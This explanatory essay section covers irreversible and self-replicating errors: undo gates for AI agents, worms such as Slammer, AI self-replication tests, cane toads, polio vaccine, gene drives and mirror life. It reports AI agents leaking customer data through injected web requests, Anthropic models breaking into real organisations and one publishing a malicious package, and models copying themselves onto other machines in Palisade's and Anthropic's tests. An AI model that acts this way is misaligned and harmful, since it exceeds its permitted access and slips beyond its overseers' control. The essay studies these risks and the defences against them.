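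Software can check on the person's behalf whether an action can be undone. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse what the agent is about to do. The gate scores the sequence by its weakest step, since one irreversible step is enough to prevent the reversal, and refuses the action if the score is too low. The search relies on a manually written list of which actions reverse which.

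They tested six models in three customer service settings. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models improved on airline bookings, but the stronger models often got worse, and one model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Customers may want something that can't be undone, and a gate that refuses it fails them. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

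Other systems let the agent act and save its state as it goes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that records the agent's working files and its memory of the task before each decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can restore both to an earlier point and try again with a note on what went wrong. In tests on long engineering tasks, agents that could do this finished more tasks than agents that carried on or started again.

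But the agent rewinds when it judges that it can make no further progress. The shop's agent had freed the space it was told to free, so it would not rewind. Rewinding can repair a failure to reach the goal, but if the goal was wrong, a person still has to notice. The system also restores only the files in the agent's own workspace. It can't reverse network requests or anything the agent has done through an outside service.

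*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next. Most of the research was about how agents store and find that information, with much less on how to correct or remove it. This gap matters because a mistake can spread through an agent's records. If an agent summarises a false report and later bases a plan on the summary, deleting the report leaves the summary and the plan in place.

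### Why restoring a file does not undo a disclosure

Suppose the shop's agent emails the customer table to the wrong supplier instead of deleting it. The shop still has the table, so there is nothing to restore. It can delete the message from its own outbox, and perhaps from the supplier's inbox, but it can't make the supplier forget what was in the table or prove that nobody made a copy.

A backup protects against losing content, but it can't undo a disclosure, which puts a copy in the wrong hands. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even when the sender can delete the message afterwards. Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is irreversible for the same reason.

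The shop may still be able to limit what the recipient can do with the information. If the agent leaked a password, the shop can change it, which makes the leaked copy useless. The shop has no way to do this for a customer's medical history. Speed matters even with the password, because an intruder who uses it in the first hour may take things that can't be replaced.

Disclosures are also easy to miss, because an agent can leak information through actions that look like reading. A web address can contain data, so an agent tricked by an attacker can send out a customer's details just by requesting a page. Waghmare and Sufi's gate therefore treats almost any outside contact as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 29 recorded attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the gate would have required confirmation every time. A simpler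 rule that required confirmation only when an agent was about to change something would have caught 18. Catching the other 11 depended on treating a web visit as a possible leak.

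## Self-replication: errors that copy themselves

When the shop's agent emails the customer table to the wrong supplier, it creates one extra copy, and there will be no more unless somebody makes them. A self-replicating error makes more copies by itself, which changes how much a clean-up can achieve.

Suppose a factory sells 1,000 kettles with a dangerous switch and then recalls them. If customers return 990, ten dangerous kettles remain, and next year there will still be no more than ten. A family that kills 990 of the 1,000 clothes moths in its house has also removed 99% of the problem, but the remaining moths can breed, and there could be 1,000 again by the end of the summer.

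### The reproduction number

A population of copies grows if its reproduction number, R, is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. R is the average number of new copies that each copy produces. If R is 2, ten copies produce 20, which produce 40. If R is 0.5, ten copies produce five, which produce two or three, and soon there are none.

For a program that spreads between computers, R is roughly the number of machines each copy infects in a day, multiplied by the number of days it runs before somebody removes it. A program that infects two machines a day and runs for three days has an R of 6. People can lower R by removing copies sooner or by making machines harder to infect. If they protect a share p of the machines, and the program picks its targets at random, only 1 − p of its attempts still succeed, so R falls to R × (1 − p). This is below 1 when

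p > 1 − 1/R

If R is 6, the program will die out once people protect just over 83% of the machines, even though the rest remain vulnerable. If R is 100, they need to protect more than 99%. The formula can give too low a figure if the unprotected machines mostly contact one another, because the program can keep spreading among them.

How long people have to respond depends on the doubling time, which R doesn't measure. A program that makes six copies in three days has the same R as one that makes six in three minutes.

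### Why recall is harder than shutdown

To shut down a single system, people need one correction channel that works. A recall needs a working channel to every copy, and the copies may be on machines whose owners live in another country or don't know that anything is wrong. If the recall misses some copies and R is still above 1, it only buys time. When a share s of the copies survives and nothing else changes, the population returns to its old size after roughly

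doubling time × log₂(1/s)

The table applies this to 75,000 copies. Two of the doubling times come from worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without human help. The three-day figure is only illustrative.

| Doubling time | 10% survive | 1% survive | One copy survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (Slammer, 2003) | 28 seconds | 56 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| 37 minutes (Code Red, 2001) | 2 hours | 4.1 hours | 10 hours |
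| 3 days | 10 days | 20 days | 49 days |

A single surviving copy can also die out by chance, if somebody removes it before it spreads. In the simplest model, where copies appear and disappear at constant rates, the chance that it dies out is 1/R. With an R of 2, a single copy dies out half the time, but ten copies all die out only about once in 1,000 times. A recall that leaves ten copies has therefore almost certainly failed, unless people have also protected enough machines.

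### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread across the early internet. It infected several thousand machines and disrupted communication throughout the network, according to Moore, Shannon and colleagues' *Internet Quarantine*.

Morris apparently wanted the worm to spread unnoticed, so each machine had to run only one copy at a time. A new copy checked whether the machine already had one, and if so, one of the two would normally quit. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by running a decoy that gave the same answer as a real copy. Morris therefore had some of the copies ignore the check.

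Morris made that share far too large. As more machines became infected, each machine received more visits, and some of those visits left another copy running. The copies piled up until machines could run nothing else. A friend of his sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the disrupted network delivered it too late to help much.

Releasing the worm was misuse, since Morris had no right to run it on other people's machines. Those machines overloaded because of a design fault in a rule he had added to make the worm harder to remove.

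### Slammer

The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had already released a patch for. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, and it reached at least 75,000 in all.

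Early on, each copy infected about seven machines a minute. To bring R, the number of machines each copy infects before it is removed, down to 1 by removal alone, people would have had to remove each copy within about nine seconds. If removal had taken an hour, R would have been about 420, and people would have had to patch 99.8% of the machines beforehand to bring it down to 1.

Slammer's traffic overloaded networks and led to cancelled flights, cash machine failures and interference with elections, although the worm contained no instructions to damage anything. Within an hour, many sites had begun to block that traffic, which was unusually easy because the worm used a network port that little else needed. Moore and colleagues point out that the filters eased the congestion but didn't limit the infection, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could.

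Even so, people could get rid of Slammer. It existed only in a machine's working memory, so a restart removed it and the patch kept it out. Without the patch, a restarted machine was likely to be reinfected soon, because at its peak the worm was probing fast enough to cover over 90% of the internet in little more than ten minutes. If administrators had restarted 99% of the 75,000 infected machines at once and patched none of them, 750 copies would have remained. Starting at its early growth rate and slowing as clean machines ran out, the worm would have been back on half of the machines in 56 seconds and on 90% in 83 seconds. Network congestion would have made both times longer.

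Most of Slammer's victims could correct the damage, although some travellers missed flights, which could not be undone. Because the worm replicated, no one could stop it in time, but the same simple fix worked on every copy and no owner wanted to keep one. Moore and colleagues warned that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped probing once it had infected everything, then remained on over 75,000 machines to do harm later. People might never have identified many of those machines.

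### How fast containment has to be

A patch protects a machine permanently, but people install patches slowly. Code Red infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in July 2001. It took 16 days for most of them to be patched, and thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues therefore studied blocking the traffic between infected and healthy machines. They simulated a worm like Code Red and measured how quickly the blocking had to begin.

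They compared two ways to contain a worm. A blacklist makes healthy machines ignore any machine known to be infected. A content filter recognises the data that the worm sends and blocks it whichever machine it comes from. If every machine on the internet took part, a blacklist could hold the infection to 1% after a day only if it listed each infected machine within 20 minutes. A content filter could achieve the same result if it started within two hours of the outbreak.

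The 20-minute limit is the point at which R equals 1. Each simulated copy tried ten random addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, so it reached a vulnerable machine roughly every 20 minutes. If the blacklist works faster than that, it cuts off the average copy before it infects anything.

The content filter has more time because the worm's copies are identical, so one description blocks them all, including those not yet made. If the worm altered its data each time it spread, the filter would lose this advantage and do no better than the blacklist.

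Faster worms leave much less time to respond. If a worm spread ten times as fast as the simulated Code Red, the blacklist had to act within three minutes to keep the infection to a tenth of the machines, and the filter within 18 minutes. For a worm a hundred times as fast, the filter had about two minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that detection and blocking would have to be automatic.

In practice, some network operators won't install the filter. When the 100 largest networks installed it, they covered 99.7% of the paths between vulnerable machines. Even if they reacted in under a second, the worm ten times as fast as Code Red still infected at least 18% of those machines within a day. Without filters, each copy of that worm would find about 700 vulnerable machines a day. Blocking 99.7% of the paths leaves about two a day, so R in the threshold formula stays above 1.

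These deadlines come from simulations of the 2001 internet, so they don't apply directly to today's networks. The effect of the missing 0.3% is more general, because it depends only on R.

### Bombs, worms and tiny machines

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, thought replication set some new technologies apart from every earlier weapon. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, pointed out that a bomb explodes only once, whereas "one bot can become many". He had in mind robots, engineered organisms and nanobots, which are hypothetical machines on the scale of molecules. He also noted that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. He expected the new technologies to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause a disaster, perhaps by accident.

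Joy's comparison explains how a small mistake could become a large one, but it leaves out how much harm each copy does and how hard the copies are to remove. The Slammer worm copied itself at least 75,000 times and did far less damage than one bomb dropped on a city. Replication multiplies the harm a single copy does, so if that harm is slight and easy to undo, the total may be bearable.

Joy made an exception for computer networks, where he thought runaway replication could at worst disable a machine or take down a network. Three years later, the Slammer worm delayed flights. As more physical equipment depends on networks, their failure becomes harder to dismiss as a nuisance.

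His fears about nanotechnology drew on the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) warned about machines that could build copies of themselves from ordinary materials. A machine that copied itself every 1,000 seconds would have more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours, if it didn't run out of material or energy first. At that rate, a small design mistake could become impossible to contain before anyone understood it.

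In 2004 Drexler revised this picture in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, written with Chris Phoenix. They argued that molecular-scale manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. A factory of fixed machines could make the same products, including parts for other factories, but it would depend on outside supplies and instructions, and none of its parts could survive and multiply outside it. Phoenix and Drexler still thought somebody might build a dangerous replicator on purpose, but that it would be difficult.

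If they are right, designers can often leave out replication and still make roughly what they want. They can't leave it out of a living organism, and the whole purpose of a gene drive is to spread a chosen gene through a wild population.

### A package on 15 systems

Software can also reach many machines without replicating. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the environment connected. The fault was in how people had set up the test, which gave the models false information about where they were and led them to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

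One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public software library. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that 15 systems ran it.

The 15 installations of the package came from a central library. Removing the package from the library stops further downloads and leaves a fixed number of installations to find and clean up. R is above zero only if an installed package spreads more copies. The package was a program that Mythos 5 had written, and the model itself stayed on the computers where it was already running.

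An intruder could still do serious damage on 15 systems, and a package in a popular library might reach thousands before anyone removed it. But a recall that reached 99% of those systems would leave only 1% still affected.

### Tests of replication in AI

An AI model consists of its weights, the software that runs them and a computer powerful enough for both. To replicate, a model must get its weights running on another computer, and the new copy must be able to do the same. Researchers have been testing parts of this process since at least 2024.

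Researchers at Fudan University gave two older models ten attempts each to make a separate working copy of themselves. Meta's Llama model succeeded 50% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen 90%. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* stresses that the researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them the tools to do it. The results show that the models could copy themselves when told to, but not that a model would do so on its own.

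In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI tested five models with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering obtaining resources, getting weights out of a protected system, starting a copy and keeping it running. The models completed many of the tasks, but Black and colleagues found that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating.

A model that can copy itself won't necessarily do so without being told. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which agents had an ordinary job, such as keeping a service running under heavy demand, and no instruction to replicate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) used similar jobs on a cluster of computers set up like a real company's. Tests of this kind are the closest to goal misspecification, because an agent told only to keep a service available could copy itself to do so. However, starting extra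 copies is a normal way to handle heavy demand, and the company's staff can delete them as long as they run on its own cluster.

### From 6% to 81% in a year

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI security, published a test in which agents had to break into another computer and start a working copy of themselves there. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* gives the results for individual models.

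| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% |

Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them install Qwen instead, which means the 81% is not a rate of self-replication. Models that tried to copy themselves succeeded at most a third of the time. Still, after a single instruction, the smaller Qwen model spread from one computer to the next through Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The team then stopped it while the last copy was still working.

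Palisade also simulated what would happen if copies kept spreading at the measured rate and never ran out of targets. Starting from Claude Opus, the simulation reached 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit, since the researchers had chosen weakly defended computers and told the agents which ones to attack. A real replicator would have to find vulnerable computers with powerful enough processors by itself.

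Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environment to "soft jelly". He expected even moderate monitoring to catch a real attempt, because the model would have to send 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new machine. At two bytes per parameter, the Qwen model that crossed four countries would take up about 54 gigabytes, more than 100 million times the size of Slammer, whose whole program was 376 bytes. Size is an obstacle, but it matters less as smaller models become more capable.

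### Cheap devices

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months from being able to spread across household devices such as television boxes, without needing powerful processors. They expect such a replicator to take days to double in number, but to be hard to shut down because there would be no central point to switch off.

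*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a 26-billion-parameter model running across 15 connected television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) a second, so a 100-word paragraph would take over five minutes. In a separate test on eight simulated devices, a model called GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials. The researchers had left a way into each device that required no password, so they describe the result as an upper bound.

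Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, the most suited to cheap hardware, did worse. They could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, though matching it would mean passing a simplified test. They also write that no full rogue replicator exists yet.

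Michael Bailey, who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, accepts that self-replicating models are coming. But in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* he calls Anthropic's use of the term "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because of how it split a model between devices. If one working copy needs 15 devices, a replicator has to capture 15 more to make a second.

Bailey also questions how new the threat is. Mirai, a program that took over large numbers of cameras and home routers in 2016, already ran on many kinds of device, though people had to adapt it to each new kind. AI could do that work, but Bailey doesn't think Anthropic showed this convincingly. In Anthropic's tests, a nine-billion-parameter model did get itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware, which is evidence for part of the claim. If a replicator could also change how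 it spread, a single content filter might no longer stop every copy.

Other specialists question how urgent the problem is. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said nobody yet knows how likely such a replicator is.

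*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. The rating is based on the RepliBench results and one other study from 2025, so it omits the tests by Palisade and Anthropic. Those tests don't fill the main gap the paper identifies, which is that no study has shown a model replicating for long without human help while also having to find computing power, avoid detection and deal with realistic defences.

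If a slow replicator appeared, its survival would depend on how quickly people cleaned up infected devices. In an earlier effort against Mirai, cited in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, internet providers that isolated infected homes and told the customers cleared 92% of infections in 14 days. When customers weren't told, the figure was 74%. If devices were cleared at a steady rate, the number infected would halve about every four days in the first case and every seven in the second. A replicator that doubled every five days would die out if providers told their customers but keep growing if they didn't. One that doubled every three days would keep growing in either case.

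## Released organisms: cane toads, live vaccines, gene drives and mirror life

Internet providers could clear infected devices because they could contact each device's owner and someone could unplug it, but a wild toad has no owner and can't be switched off. People still release organisms on purpose to kill pests or prevent disease, and the plan often works only if the organisms breed or spread.

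### Cane toads

Queensland's sugar growers wanted to protect their cane from beetles. The cane toad, a large poisonous toad from Central and South America, eats many insects, and people had already taken it to Puerto Rico and Hawaii to control pests. *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations* traces the Australian toads to 101 animals collected in Hawaii in 1935. Thousands of their offspring were released along the Queensland coast.

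The toads didn't control the beetles, and *Cane Toads on Cowpats* calls the attempt "futile". This was mainly a design fault, because the growers had a sensible goal and chose the wrong means. But their plan also left out what would happen to animals that ate the toads. Many of Australia's large frog-eating predators have no resistance to toad poison. According to *Choose your meals carefully*, the yellow-spotted monitor, a large lizard, declined by more than 90% where the toads arrived and is still rare there. Another lizard, the lace monitor, also suffered at first but remains common in many places the toads reached long ago.

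The same paper puts the toads' range at over 1.2 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of France. *Mechanisms, costs, and carry‐over effects of cannibal‐induced developmental plasticity* notes that a female can lay up to 40,000 eggs at a time. Only two of her offspring have to survive and breed to keep the population steady. Toads at the western edge of the invasion move much faster than those elsewhere, so the front has sped up since 1935.

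A smaller invasion in Cape Town suggests how hard it would be to recall the cane toad. The guttural toad, a different species, has lived in one part of the city since about 2000. An eradication programme removed more than 5,000 toads and thousands of eggs and tadpoles between 2010 and 2015, but *Herping the African Continent* reports that the toad is still expanding around the city. Introducing the cane toad was a wasted effort for Queensland's growers and came much closer to an unrecoverable error for the yellow-spotted monitor.

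### Oral polio vaccine

The toads caused damage and brought little benefit. Oral polio vaccine has prevented an enormous amount of paralysis, but it too can spread and change after release. It contains live poliovirus, weakened so that it multiplies in the gut and produces immunity but very rarely causes disease. The virus's genes change as it multiplies. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015) explains that where few people are vaccinated, these changes can occasionally produce a virus that paralyses people again.

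Health authorities wanted immunity, and the oral polio vaccine provided it. The fault lay in the means rather than the goal, because the weakening of the virus was not permanent. For decades, the vaccine's benefits still clearly outweighed this harm. Wild polio caused an estimated 350,000 cases in 1988 and 37 in 2016, according to *The global switch from trivalent oral polio vaccine*. Jorba, Diop and colleagues (2017), in *Update on Vaccine-Derived Polioviruses*, credit the oral vaccine with the decline. Circulating viruses derived from the vaccine caused 686 known cases between 2006 and 2015, or roughly 75 a year. That is far fewer than 350,000 but more than 37, so the balance of benefit and harm had shifted.

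The vaccine contained three types of poliovirus, and type 2 caused more than 97% of those 686 cases. Wild type 2 had caused no known case since 1999. Health authorities therefore decided to remove type 2 from the vaccine everywhere at once. *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines* reports that immunisation programmes had been using about 2 billion doses a year. All 155 countries and territories that used the oral vaccine made the change in April and May 2016. Farrell, Hampton and colleagues (2017) report in *Monitoring and Validation of the Global Replacement of tOPV with bOPV* that several hundred thousand facilities were involved.

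The recall of vials was remarkable, but it couldn't remove the virus already passing between people. *Virologic Monitoring of Poliovirus Type 2* (Diop, Asghar and colleagues, 2017) lists five countries with type 2 outbreaks in 2015, the year before the switch. Stopping the vaccine also meant that children born afterwards didn't get the protection it gave. They got a dose of injected, inactivated vaccine, which protects against paralysis but does much less to stop the virus spreading through the gut. Each year's births therefore gave any surviving type 2 virus more children to infect, which raised its reproduction number.

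Outbreaks of vaccine-derived poliovirus followed in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Horn of Africa. Investigators can estimate how long such a strain has circulated because one stretch of its genes changes by about ten letters a year, according to *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks*. A type 2 strain officially counts as vaccine-derived once it has six changes in that stretch. This takes about seven months at the average rate, so the virus may spread for months before it meets the definition.

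To stop the outbreaks, health workers had to give children the type 2 oral vaccine again, which could start new outbreaks wherever too few children received it. The eradication programme later commissioned a formal evaluation, which judged the switch a failure. The main fix has been nOPV2, a redesigned type 2 vaccine that the World Health Organization authorised for emergency use in 2020. Its designers altered the virus's genes to make it much less likely to regain virulence, but it is still a live virus and can do so where too few children are vaccinated.

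### How a gene drive spreads

Unlike the vaccine virus, which spreads as a side effect, a gene drive is a piece of DNA designed to spread. Normally, an animal with one copy of a gene passes it to half its offspring. A drive based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts the matching place on the partner chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. The animal then has two copies in the cells that make its eggs or sperm, so nearly all its offspring can inherit the drive.

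Suppose each mosquito has two offspring that survive to breed, which keeps the population steady. Ten carriers of an ordinary gene would produce ten carriers. If the copying works 90% of the time, 95% of the offspring inherit the drive, so ten carriers produce 19. The table also assumes that carriers have 10% fewer offspring than other mosquitoes.

| How often copying works | Offspring that inherit the gene | New carriers per carrier | Ten carriers after ten generations |
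|---|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary gene) | 50% | 0.9 | 3 or 4 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.35 | 201 |
| 90% | 95% | 1.71 | 2,138 |

These figures hold only while carriers are rare and mate with wild mosquitoes. A rare drive tends to spread if f × (1 + P) is above 1, where P is how often copying works and f is the carriers' fitness compared with wild animals. With P at 0.9, the drive could spread even if carriers had up to 47% fewer offspring than wild mosquitoes. Natural selection would quickly remove an ordinary gene that reduced offspring that much.

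A gene drive sometimes fails to copy itself, and the cell instead repairs the cut in a way that changes the target, so the drive can't cut there again. These resistant versions of the gene then compete with the drive. Some articles suggested that resistance would stop a drive from invading wild populations and might even serve as a safeguard for experiments.

Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with simulations in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*. In one, they released 15 carriers into a population of 500. The drive had the same 10% handicap and copied itself successfully half the time, which is low for published drives. It rose to about 35% of all copies of the gene before resistant copies eventually displaced it. Releasing ten animals was almost always enough for the drive to take hold.

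They then split the population into five groups, with one animal moving between groups every two generations on average. At moderate rates of copying, the drive almost always reached another group. To keep the drive's peak frequency below 10%, more than half the gene copies had to be resistant before release. Surveys of flour beetles had found that about 10% were resistant on average.

A drive that dies out can still leave a permanent change, since the resistant versions it created remain. Noble and colleagues therefore doubted that a "contained" field trial would stay contained, even on an island. Their model assumes random mating within each group and leaves out local ecology. The threshold of ten also depends on family size, and would be about 258 for an animal with 100 surviving offspring per mating. The simulations cover drives that alter a population, not drives that wipe one out, which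 might vanish before they reach the next population.

A gene drive can spread without doing much harm. Noble and colleagues thought most laboratory drives were unlikely to change an ecosystem, and were more worried that an unauthorised release would turn the public against uses that could save millions of lives. The danger depends on what the drive does and where it goes. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) discusses New Zealand's plan to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. Possums are pests in New Zealand but native wildlife in Australia. If a carrier of a drive designed to eliminate possums crossed the Tasman Sea, the drive could eliminate them in Australia too, because nothing in it distinguishes one country from the other. That would be goal misspecification in nearly the same sense as an incomplete proxy, because the designers would have left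 out a condition that mattered to them.

### Limiting a drive or taking it back

One remedy is to design the drive to stop on its own. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* lists several such designs. A split drive has two separate parts, and the part needed for copying isn't inherited more often than normal, so copying stops once that part becomes rare. A daisy-chain drive has several parts, each of which boosts the inheritance of the next. Nothing boosts the first part, so it disappears, then the second does, and so on until the drive stops.

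Other drives spread only if carriers make up more than a certain share of the population, so if a few carriers strayed into a neighbouring country, the drive would die out there. People could in principle remove such a drive by releasing enough wild animals to push carriers back below that share, which makes it the closest to reversible of the releases discussed here. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020) studied designs of this kind in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*. These designs should also be less prone to resistance.

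The drawback of a local drive is that it helps only the area where it is released. It needs larger releases, perhaps repeated ones, and somebody has to organise them in every region. That could be practical for rats on an island, but for malaria across a continent the work could be enormous. Noble and colleagues thought malaria prevention was one of the few aims that suited a self-propagating drive, because it requires reaching every wild population of the mosquito.

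If a self-propagating drive has escaped, scientists could release a second drive that overwrites the first. This would replace a harmful gene, but it wouldn't restore the original animals, because the CRISPR machinery would remain in the population. The second drive also relies on the same technology that just failed, and it would have to catch up with a drive that is already spreading. Any harm to other species in the meantime would need separate repair.

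In a recent experiment, researchers in California and Maryland worked with a natural gene variant that makes one species of mosquito almost unable to carry malaria. *A Single Genetic Tweak Stops Mosquitoes from Spreading Malaria*, by Roberts, describes their "phantom" gene drive, which can spread this variant and then disappear. The variant would remain, so the drive's disappearance is reassuring only if the variant is harmless.

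### Waiting for a mosquito trial

Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. Target Malaria, a research consortium, hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030. Its drive makes female mosquitoes sterile, and News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that it has suppressed populations in large cages. In December 2025, Target Malaria published a version that also produces mostly male offspring and eliminated caged populations. The Citizen's *Tanzania scientists develop gene-drive mosquito technology in major malaria breakthrough* reports that scientists in Tanzania presented their own drive, meant to stop mosquitoes from transmitting malaria, in June 2026.

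Burkina Faso suspended Target Malaria's work in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Ali Tapsoba, a campaigner there, wants a moratorium because he thinks reducing mosquito numbers could have unpredictable effects on the environment. Target Malaria's researchers reply that the mosquitoes they target don't seem to be essential to any food chain and that other species may fill the same role. Ifedayo Adetifa, the former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, has asked who would be liable for harm and whether anyone could stop a release once it had begun.

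Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024. If a gene drive could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 61,000 more deaths, which are irreversible too. Cage trials can't establish how many deaths a drive would prevent, because a cage has no seasons, migration or other species. It would be reasonable to test self-limiting drives first, since people can learn from them while the release can still be reversed. But if the self-propagating version would have worked, people would die during those tests whom it could have saved.

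### How well engineered containment holds

Engineers can also try to keep an organism from surviving outside the laboratory. The usual method is to make a microbe depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, so that it should die if it gets out. Researchers test this by removing the chemical and measuring the share of cells that still grow, called the escape rate. *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch* gives the US National Institutes of Health guideline as at most one surviving cell per 100 million.

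Measured escape rates vary widely. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* reports 1.4 escape mutations per 100,000 cell divisions. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* reports between 1.8 and 29 escapers per million cells in 18 strains, but most tests were at the limit of detection, so the true rates may be lower. *Bacillus subtilis* strains in *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis* produced fewer than 3.67 escapers per ten billion cells over 15 days.

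A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria. At the lowest rate above, over 300 of them could still escape the dependence. At the guideline rate, 10,000 would escape, and at 1.4 per 100,000, about 14 million would.

Evolution makes this worse. While the chemical is present, a mutant that can live without it has little advantage. Outside, where the chemical is absent, every cell that still needs it dies, and only the mutant's descendants remain. Selection against the containment is therefore strongest where people most need it.

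Engineers can add a second dependence. If each fails in one cell in 100 million, and the failures are independent, both fail together in one cell in ten thousand trillion, or about one cell in every 10,000 litres. But both also fail together if a technician takes the wrong strain out of the freezer or somebody deliberately removes them.

For most engineered microbes, a few cells escaping containment is probably tolerable. Laboratory strains tend to compete poorly with wild bacteria, and safety also depends partly on the viruses and predators that attack them as they do other bacteria.

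### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, though chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which last longer in the body because enzymes can't easily break them down.

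A mirror cell would be a convenient factory for these molecules, and early enthusiasts also expected it to be safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the hope for an industrial biology so separate from the rest of life that no virus could infect it and nothing would degrade it. That specification left out the role of infection and predation in keeping bacteria in check. As with CFCs, the same resistance that made mirror cells attractive for industrial use could make them dangerous if they escaped.

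In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, published in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues described the danger of mirror bacteria. Some of them had long hoped to create such bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. They argue that some common bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, which exist in many natural environments and inside animals, so mirror versions could probably grow there too. Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, and many predators might not be able to eat them.

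Immune systems might also fail to detect mirror bacteria, because they recognise invaders largely by molecular shape. Experiments show that mirror proteins don't reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and immune defences normally clear them. If those defences failed, mirror bacteria could keep multiplying. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

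Adamala and colleagues considered the obvious remedies and found them inadequate. People might make mirror antibiotics or release mirror viruses, but couldn't spread them through every forest and ocean while the bacteria evolved. A safeguard that makes the bacteria depend on a laboratory chemical could fail in the ways already described, and once somebody had built a contained version, others could remove the safeguards fairly easily. The researchers concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

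Replies have mostly questioned how certain the danger is. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, note that the anthrax bacterium has an outer coat made of a mirror amino acid, and that a vaccine based on it did produce antibodies. Mammals therefore have some defence, although this response works without T cells and probably wouldn't be enough to rely on. They also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist undetected, in which case the biosphere may be able to cope with them, but the paper offers no evidence of any. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers noted that reversed molecules might also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* concedes that a mirror bacterium would initially have fewer usable nutrients.

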